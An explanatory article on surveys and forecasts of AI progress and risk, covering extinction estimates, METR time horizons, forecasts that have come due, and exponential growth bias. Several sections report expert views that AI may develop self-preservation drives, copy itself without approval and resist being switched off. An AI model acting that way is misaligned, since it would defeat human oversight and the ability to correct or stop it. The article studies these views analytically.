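Analysts calculated these years from the researchers' answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 percent chance by 2030. An analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and combines all the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgment calls. Suppose three researchers' curves give chances of 90, 35 and 25 percent by 2047. The mean is 50 percent, so 2047 would be the headline date. The median is 35 percent, so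 an analyst who used medians would report a later date.

### What changed in the newest survey

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. In December 2024 the median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio.

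The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when fairly few of them change their answers. The distribution of answers is more informative. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

Critics have asked whether such numbers depend on one odd question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey answered two different questions about outcomes of this kind, and that the four versions it used in 2023 had similar medians. This makes it less likely that the wording of one question produced the numbers, but it doesn't show that the respondents had a good way of arriving at them.

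According to AI Impacts' summary, 68 percent of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

In 2024, 83 percent of the researchers surveyed considered the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern for the next 30 years, while 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The American voters who thought extinction was likely also seldom named AI as a top issue.

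The newest survey shows researchers still evenly split on the pace of AI progress, with 34 percent preferring faster and 34 percent preferring slower progress in 2024. In 2023 about 35 percent preferred each. The Decoder reported that "much faster" had three times as many supporters as "much slower" in 2023, but support for "much slower" grew from 5 to 9 percent in 2024.

Opinion may have changed more since 2024, but the later figures don't measure this because they concern the most advanced AI, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop it.

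### A tool or an agent

Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, which would presumably include research on AI.

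Field found that the answers formed two outlooks: AI as a controllable tool, and AI as a possibly uncontrollable agent. People who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation were more likely to say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

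These correlations don't show that experts belong to two separate camps, and some are weak, since Field drew a link between any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25. The average academic agreed very slightly that AIs will be tools without goals (3.09) and a little more that drives for self-preservation will emerge (3.35), so many people evidently hold some of each outlook.

| Statement (average rating, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
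|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
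| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The averages are consistent with groups of only seven safety researchers and 14 industry researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the study. Even so, the gap between safety researchers and academics on turning AI off is about three standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. The differences between academics and industry researchers are small enough that they could be noise.

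In Field's survey, safety researchers and academics hardly differed on whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they did differ on whether people could stop it. Self-replication matters to that disagreement because switching off one machine achieves little if a system has working copies elsewhere. Field didn't ask about copying, so his survey can't show whether the safety researchers had this in mind.

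### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One is "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. This is the usual explanation of why an AI might copy itself without being asked. Another is "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

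Only 21 percent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this as the share who "had heard of" it. Another 16 percent knew at least a little about it, and some of the rest had heard the name.

People who knew ideas such as scalable oversight were less likely to see AI as a tool. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

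The seven safety researchers make this comparison harder to interpret. They know the terms from their work, and their average of 1.29 means that none of them can have agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven were in the familiar group, a little over 20 percent of the rest of that group agreed. That is still well below 41 percent, but it compares only about 15 or 20 people with everyone else. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it.

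Field could test the direction of cause because he gave each participant one of four short texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to be reliable, and the warnings did not clearly change opinions more than the news article did. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments. However, five minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field, and about a fifth of the participants had dropped out by the end.

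### Copying as a risk and as a line not to cross

Few surveys ask experts to rate self-replication by itself, and about as few ask the public. The Aachen survey is an exception, though its wording, "can recreate itself", is vague.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the structured expert panel that comes closest to covering self-improving AI. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing a summary of the others' responses. It surveyed 272 experts from several countries about 24 risks, in three rounds in late 2025. "Dangerous capabilities" was among the five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm in the next five years.

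NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists self-replication among these capabilities, along with deception, cyberattacks, weapons development and manipulation. An expert could therefore rate the category as very severe because of weapons development and have no strong opinion about self-replication.

The panel's figures cover milder outcomes than those of AI Impacts, though they sound more alarming. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things continue as they are. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars would also count, and that is very far from human extinction.

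Experts have been much more explicit about copying in joint statements. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a list of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability, so the same rule applies to self-replication and self-improvement. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

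In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. They left the exact limits to governments, but the call's organizers gave self-replication without human authorization as an example of what to prohibit.

The Beijing line is stricter than a ban on autonomous replication, because it covers even systems that can't find their own money or computers. Read literally, an AI agent that can start a second copy of itself without asking already violates it. The signatories probably had something more dramatic in mind. Two people could both support the statement and still disagree about whether a given system violates it.

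Statements like these show that some leading scientists take copying seriously enough to sign, but not how common that view is. The organizers choose whom to approach, only those who agree will sign, and nobody publishes a list of those who declined. Two hundred signatures could come from 210 people who read the text or from 20,000. A signature also covers the whole text, so someone may sign because of the line on weapons and have doubts about the one on copying.

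Warnings from individuals have the same problem, because researchers who aren't alarmed rarely make the news by saying so. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Such people may still know things that a survey respondent doesn't, so their arguments deserve attention.

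### Which experts are calmer than the public?

Both the Aachen academics and Pew's experts were more positive about AI than the public, but expertise doesn't always go with less worry about AI. In Field's survey, safety researchers strongly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards agreeing with it.

Staff at the leading AI companies may also be more worried than academics about self-improvement in particular. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company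 researchers were.

Company researchers see new systems early and have money at stake, and they may also have joined these companies because they already expected AI to become extremely powerful. Academics have good reason to doubt bold predictions about AI because they know how often such predictions have failed, but many can't afford to run the largest models and may underestimate them. Twenty-five interviews are too few to separate these explanations.

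The AI Impacts surveys probably include too few researchers from the leading AI companies. Invitations go to people who publish in major conferences and journals, and these companies now publish less there. If company staff do expect faster growth, including more of them would raise the estimated likelihood of an intelligence explosion.

People can be calm about an AI development and still expect it to happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts expected AI to manage long software tasks years earlier than the public did. An expert may be relaxed about a development because they expect it to go well, while a member of the public may be relaxed because they don't expect it at all.

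### Who bothers to reply

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, or about 10 percent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Field's response rate was also about 10 percent.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The headline "half of AI researchers" comes from the 51 percent of respondents who saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If researchers with that view were twice as likely as others to fill in a survey about the future of AI, only 34 percent of all those invited would hold it. If they were half as likely to reply, perhaps because they are tired of the subject, the true figure would be 68 percent.

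AI Impacts checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups it could compare, but the opinions of people who didn't answer are still unknown. The field itself may also attract optimists, since people who think AI is a dead end are unlikely to spend years researching it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

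Before a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, attendees answered a slightly changed version of the AI Impacts question about extinction. Their average answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 percent in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The changed wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

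Nonresponse has been a concern since surveys of AI researchers began. More than a decade ago, Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked the 100 most cited people in AI for their views on its future. In the invitation letter, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025), they warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and they asked people to reply even if they thought the exercise was futile.

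## Forecasts of AI progress that can be checked

Researchers can score a forecast if it names a date and a measurement. If someone predicts that an AI system will solve 75 percent of a fixed set of maths problems by the end of 2030, anyone can look up the result in January 2031. But if someone ticks the fifth of six boxes for "learns faster than humans" in a survey, no later event can show that they were wrong.

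To be checkable, a forecast needs a measurement as well as a date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes Elon Musk's claim from December 2024 that AI was "increasingly likely" to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. That date has passed, but people can still argue about whether he was right, because he didn't explain what would count as surpassing human intelligence.

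### How the panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same panel about once a month since June 2025. In the first three surveys, the panel included 339 experts (119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly in tournaments about world politics.

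Each question comes with background information, a current figure where one exists, and a rule for settling the answer. When the answer is an amount, most questions ask for three numbers. For example, the experts' typical answers for the share of US work hours in 2030 that people will do with the help of generative AI were 9, 18 and 28 percent. Someone who gives these numbers thinks there is a one in four chance that the share will be below 9 percent, an even chance that it will be below 18, and a one in four chance that it will be above 28. The "median expert" is the one whose middle number ranks halfway among all the experts' middle numbers.

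The Institute pays prizes for accuracy, so panelists have a reason to report what they really expect. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

The public group is not typical of the public. It consists largely of people who were especially engaged in the Institute's earlier studies, and the median member spent 29 minutes on each survey. The Institute weights their answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age, income and party, but weighting can't correct for their practice at forecasting. The expert group is also biased, because people with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, made up 14 percent of those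 invited but 28 percent of those who responded, though adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

A panel lets researchers see who changes their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this may help distinguish real changes of opinion from noise. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale whose top score, 10, means an effect as momentous as the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

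### Time horizons and doubling times

The panel's most relevant questions use the time horizon, a measure from METR, the research group that also tests for autonomous replication. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 or 80 percent.

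If a system has an 80% horizon of three hours, METR would expect it to succeed four times out of five on a task that takes a person three hours. The system itself usually finishes such tasks several times faster than the person. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

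The doubling time is how long it takes for the best system's horizon to double. If it stays constant,

later horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months passed ÷ doubling time in months)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that AI time horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though METR later found an error that had modestly inflated the horizons of recent models. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon.

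### What people expected in spring 2026

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. It told them the record was 1.5 hours. It also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The first two columns of figures in the table show each group's median answers. The last two show the doubling times these medians imply, assuming each group's milestone falls in the middle of its median year.

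| Group | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Even odds of eight-hour tasks by | Implied doubling time, rest of 2026 | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

Experts and superforecasters expected the record to keep doubling at almost exactly its long-run rate, once every seven months, for the rest of 2026. Doubling every four months would have taken it from 1.5 hours to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

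All three groups then expected a slowdown. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours around September 2027. The public's two medians imply that the horizon will double in eight months and then take more than seven years to double again. Hardly anyone can have had that pattern in mind. The median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other, and people probably didn't check whether their two answers fit together. Some may also have assumed linear growth, a tendency called exponential growth bias.

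On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'. As of September 2, 2026, METR's list had no newer model, so it didn't yet show whether the experts' median was also too low.

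METR may not be able to provide them. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos had already reached at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. If the 50% horizon stays about five times as long as the 80% horizon, a system with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours. To measure that, METR would need many more long tasks and would have to pay skilled people for days of work on each one.

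### Forecasts that have come due

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming ability. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, about five years ahead of that forecast. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress.

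The test had only 15 problems, though. According to a note below the Institute's post, each of the four best earlier models had solved just one. Together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems, so it was about three too low. The forecast was clearly too low, but "33 percent instead of 14" makes the error sound more precise than it is.

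Earlier forecasts were also too low. In 2022 the Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. Events with an 8.6 percent chance should happen about one time in twelve, so one such miss is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. But both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

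The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that subject experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. These questions covered all the tournament's subjects, not just AI, so the result doesn't show whether AI experts are better than superforecasters at forecasting AI.

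In summer 2025, the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 19 percent. The median expert predicted that it would reach 75 percent by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50 percent. Only 23 percent of the experts and 6 percent of the public expected a score of 90 percent or more. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, an even harder set that the forecasting question left out, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model would presumably do at least as well on the easier tiers, so both groups' forecasts seem to have been much too low, especially the public's.

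Even this question may not have a clear answer. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Under its rules, the Institute will try to have models tested on the original April 2025 version if the problems change. A model that correctly solves a faulty problem could then lose the point.

The misses so far have all been underestimates, which is more worrying than their size. If the medians were good, about half the results would be above them and half below. But the results aren't independent, since one period of unexpectedly fast progress can raise the scores on every test. Also, a forecast for 2030 that is too low can be proved wrong in 2026, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. The earliest misses will therefore mostly be underestimates, even if the panel overestimated just as many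 things. This timing effect doesn't explain the misses in the 2022 forecasts for 2025, because their date has passed.

### Do high scores exaggerate what AI can do?

A common reply is that tests make AI look more capable than it is at real work, and METR largely agrees. Its tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The people METR times are also new to each task, so they are more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who knows the project. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically.

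METR found similar exponential growth in other areas, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, but the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. So an AI system could complete a programming task that takes a person a day and still fail at a task in some other job that takes a person a few minutes.

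This reply doesn't excuse the forecasting errors, because the panelists were asked to predict test scores and knew it. It does mean that an expert whose forecast was too low on a coding test may still be right about how much AI will change people's work. Most of the panel's questions about that aren't due to be resolved until 2030 or later.

The experts seem to see a wide gap between AI doing well on tests and AI doing people's jobs. They gave even odds of success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, but their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The question defined AGI as AI that can outperform about 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

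### The public expects fast learning but late milestones

In the Aachen survey, the public was confident that AI would learn faster than people, and thought this more likely than the academics did. But in the Institute's panel, the public usually expects less progress than experts do. *Introducing LEAP*, which summarizes the panel's first three surveys, reports that the public predicted less progress than experts in 71 percent of comparable forecasts and more in 21 percent.

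Part of this contradiction may not be real, because the gap between the groups in the Aachen survey could be due to chance. A person can also believe that AI learns quickly and still doubt that it will soon manage a full day's programming. But the German public was clearly confident, which seems at odds with the American public's expectation that AI won't manage that until 2037.

One explanation is that people give higher answers to vague questions than to precise ones. The panel tests this more fairly than the Aachen survey because the same people answered both kinds of question. One question described a "rapid progress" scenario in which, by the end of 2030, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The public's average answer was 26 percent, and the experts' was 23 percent. On the FrontierMath question, the public's answer was 25 points below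 the experts'.

This is weak support for the explanation because the question is poorly suited to testing it. Respondents estimated what share of the panelists would choose the scenario as the best description of reality. Murphy and colleagues first presented the answers as chances that the scenario would come true, and the Institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the mistake. Someone who expects 26 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that progress will be rapid. The question also offered three scenarios, so people who had no idea might have given each about a third. A little guessing would therefore be enough to put the public above the experts.

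Other answers count against the explanation. The public gave a 43 percent chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity or the car, while the experts gave 63 percent, and that question is very vague. On one very precise question, the public expected faster change than the experts did. The Institute asked when three companies, each with no more than five employees, would each be worth at least 10 billion dollars. The public's median answer was 2031, the experts' 2032 and the superforecasters' 2033.

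The surveys also questioned different people at different times. Germans who took a ten-minute survey just after ChatGPT came out may have thought differently about AI from Americans who had already spent weeks on forecasting studies. This could explain much of the difference in results, but no survey has asked both groups the same questions. The choice of experts probably matters less, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on the panel gave similar forecasts. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because members of the public who had been accurate in earlier studies didn't systematically expect more or less progress than those who had been inaccurate.

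Unfamiliar units might be another reason. Few people understand a measure like an 80% time horizon, and those who don't may choose a distant year to be safe. But the public also gave lower forecasts than the experts for things that are easy to picture. It expected self-driving cars to provide 12% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 (experts said 20%) and AI to help with 10% of work hours (experts said 18%).

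Seeing a current figure before answering could also hold people's forecasts down. This effect, which psychologists call anchoring, is a known problem in expert surveys too. The Aachen survey showed no figures, while the panel saw that the record was 1.5 hours. The public's median of 3 hours is double that, and all three groups' answers were close together, as one would expect if everyone started from the same number. But the current figure for self-driving trips was only 0.27 percent, and the public still predicted more than 40 times that. Anchoring may have influenced the forecast for the end of 2026, but it can't easily explain why people who saw the same 1.5 hours gave dates as far apart as 2028 and 2037.

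The forecasts about medicines suggest that the public and experts differ mainly in how they expect growth to continue. The Institute asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. For 2027, the public's median was 2.5 percent, higher than the experts' 1.6 percent. For 2030, the two medians didn't differ reliably. For 2040, the public expected 15 percent and the experts 25 percent. Over those 13 years, the public expected a sixfold increase and the experts almost a sixteenfold one. The time-horizon answers follow a similar pattern, with the groups close together for 2026 and seven years apart on the later milestone.

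If this explanation is right, the public expects AI progress to level off sooner than experts do, rather than thinking poorly of today's AI. Responses to a statement such as "learns faster than humans" would not reveal this, because the statement doesn't cover what happens after AI has overtaken people. A better test would give the same people both the Aachen statement and the time-horizon question, and show the current record to only half of them.

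## Experiments and interviews on how people picture growth and learning machines

If the public expects AI progress to level off sooner than experts do, one possible reason is exponential growth bias. This is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor, often by treating it as if it grew by a constant amount. Psychologists have studied the bias since the 1970s, mostly with number series, loans and epidemics.

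Other researchers have studied whether people believe computer programs can learn, and which futures they can picture when asked about AI. The findings help narrow down what could explain the Aachen ratings, although the studies were not designed for that purpose.

### Half a century of low guesses

In the best-known experiment, which Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975, participants saw the first values of a yearly index and estimated its value for 1979. The index grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so the correct answer was about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of the participants guessed less than half of that, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth.

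A simple formula describes these answers. If the numbers multiply by g at each step, people continue them as if they multiplied by only

perceived factor = α × g^β

where α is 1 or slightly more. Someone who saw the growth correctly would have a β of 1, but it was typically below 0.2, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, a follow-up that Wagenaar published with Han Timmers in 1978.

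If the number of AI copies doubles every round, a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 give a perceived growth factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. After ten rounds there are 1,024 copies, but a person who thinks this way expects 4. But the formula describes people who continue a list of numbers by intuition. Someone who knows that every copy makes another one can simply double the number each round.

As the title of the follow-up indicates, showing people more of the series didn't help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports, however, that people made much smaller errors with falling instead of rising numbers, and about a quarter of them got a falling series right. AI progress can often be described either way, for example as a growing number of tasks per dollar or as a falling price per task, and people might judge the falling price more accurately.

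Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the original experiment "seriously flawed" and treats it as a case of experienced researchers underestimating exponential growth themselves. The exact percentages from 1975 therefore don't deserve much trust, but later experiments found the same bias with other tasks and other people.

Psychologists have also found the bias among people with more mathematical training and among people paid for correct answers, according to the review of earlier work in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020). The people who know least about exponential growth tend to be especially confident in their wrong forecasts. Expertise in AI may therefore not protect against the bias, and a confident answer from a member of the public is no sign that they avoided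 it.

### Loans

Mistakes about growth can cost people money. In a 1983 survey, interviewers asked American households to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments. People estimated their total repayment and then the interest rate it implied. More than 90 percent gave too low a rate, according to Stango and Zinman (2007), in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes*.

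For example, someone might expect to repay $1,200 on a $1,000 purchase, at $100 a month for a year. The annual interest rate is about 35 percent, because the customer pays back part of the debt every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. But 20 percent seems like a natural guess, since the extra $200 is 20 percent of the price. These errors grow with the rate. Stango and Zinman report in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* that when the payments implied a rate of 50 percent, the typical consumer guessed about 30 percentage points too low.

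*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) reports that households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after adjustment for many other household characteristics. They also benefited more from financial advice. The 2007 paper adds that these households paid about 3 to 4 percentage points more interest, but only on loans from finance companies, and only after 1981, when Congress had weakened the penalties for hiding the true rate. The bias did little harm where lenders had to state the rate clearly.

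Mistakes about loans are less direct evidence of exponential growth bias than mistakes about number series. Stango and Zinman show mathematically that the bias would produce the loan mistakes. But in the furniture example, a customer who forgets that the debt shrinks would make the same mistake without thinking about growth.

### Epidemics and attempts at correction

The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists test the bias on something people cared about. Lammers and colleagues ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when confirmed cases were doubling about every three days.

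In the first study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their guesses rose much more slowly than the actual numbers. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

In the second, half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people forget how the spread speeds up, and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses were closer to the true curve but still off, and they supported social distancing more than the others did.

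The third experiment is the most relevant to AI. Participants were told the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half answered straight away, while the other half first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173 percent higher than the first group's, although they had no extra information. They also supported social distancing and a lockdown more. The differences in support were statistically significant in both experiments, but not by a wide margin (p-values of 0.019 and 0.024).

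Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that theirs worked because the virus threatened people personally and was constantly in the news. If that is the reason, the same method might work less well for AI, since few people follow any measure of its progress.

A correct extrapolation can still be a bad forecast. Within weeks, American Covid-19 cases were no longer doubling every three days, partly because people stayed at home. Someone who ignored the arithmetic and expected the spread to slow could have made a more accurate forecast than someone who calculated the doubling correctly.

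People's answers also depend heavily on how the question describes the growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, about 110 people answered each version of a question about an epidemic. The correct answers are for a country with 974 cases, observed for 30 days. The table shows how people did when the question gave a daily growth rate and when it gave a doubling time.

| Growth described as | Correct number of cases | Median answer | Share of people with the bias |
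|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26 percent a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

With cases growing by 26 percent a day, the true figure after a month was nearly a million. The median answer was 15,000, far closer to the total of about 8,600 that would result from adding the same number of cases every day. When the growth was described by its doubling time instead, the median was 17 times as high, probably because people can work out ten doublings in their heads but not 30 increases of 26 percent.

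People did even worse when estimating how many cases would be avoided by slowing the spread from a doubling every 3 days to one every 8 days. The correct answer was about 984,000, and the median estimate was 82,000. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that 76 percent of people who had the doubling times gave a smaller effect than their own two growth forecasts implied. This could affect opinions on slowing AI. If time horizons doubled every seven months instead of every four, they would grow about 35-fold in three years instead of 512-fold, and most people would probably guess a much smaller difference.

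People misjudge exponential growth even when they see it on a graph. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each extended 20 epidemic curves during the pandemic. They underestimated growth most on an ordinary scale and when the curve showed a later stage of the epidemic. On a logarithmic scale, each step up multiplies the value instead of adding to it, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. This scale brought some predictions close to the correct values. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people who saw a logarithmic scale overestimated future growth and often misread values on the graph. On the ordinary scale, about 90 percent read the values correctly, but around 40 percent chose the wrong answer when asked to compare curves and predict which would grow more.

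### Does the bias explain forecasts about AI?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that tests for exponential growth bias in how people think about AI progress, though commentators use the idea. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* attributes people's repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". It bases this on past underestimates, which could also have occurred because growth sped up or because forecasters had good reasons to expect obstacles.

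Time horizons can show how much a straight line would cost a forecaster. METR put the 50% horizon of a leading model at 60 minutes in February 2025 and at 320 minutes in November 2025, nine months later. Early February 2026 was about 2.4 months after that. Someone who adds the same number of minutes each month would expect

320 + (320 − 60) × 2.4 ÷ 9 ≈ 390 minutes

while someone who multiplies by the same factor each month would expect

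320 × (320 ÷ 60)^(2.4 ÷ 9) ≈ 500 minutes

METR's published figure for that month's leading model was 719 minutes. It isn't strictly comparable with the other two, because METR corrected its method in between. But the correction lowered the horizons of recent models, so it can't explain why the figure is so far above both forecasts. Even an unbiased person would have guessed too low, either because growth had sped up or because measurements of such long horizons are very uncertain.

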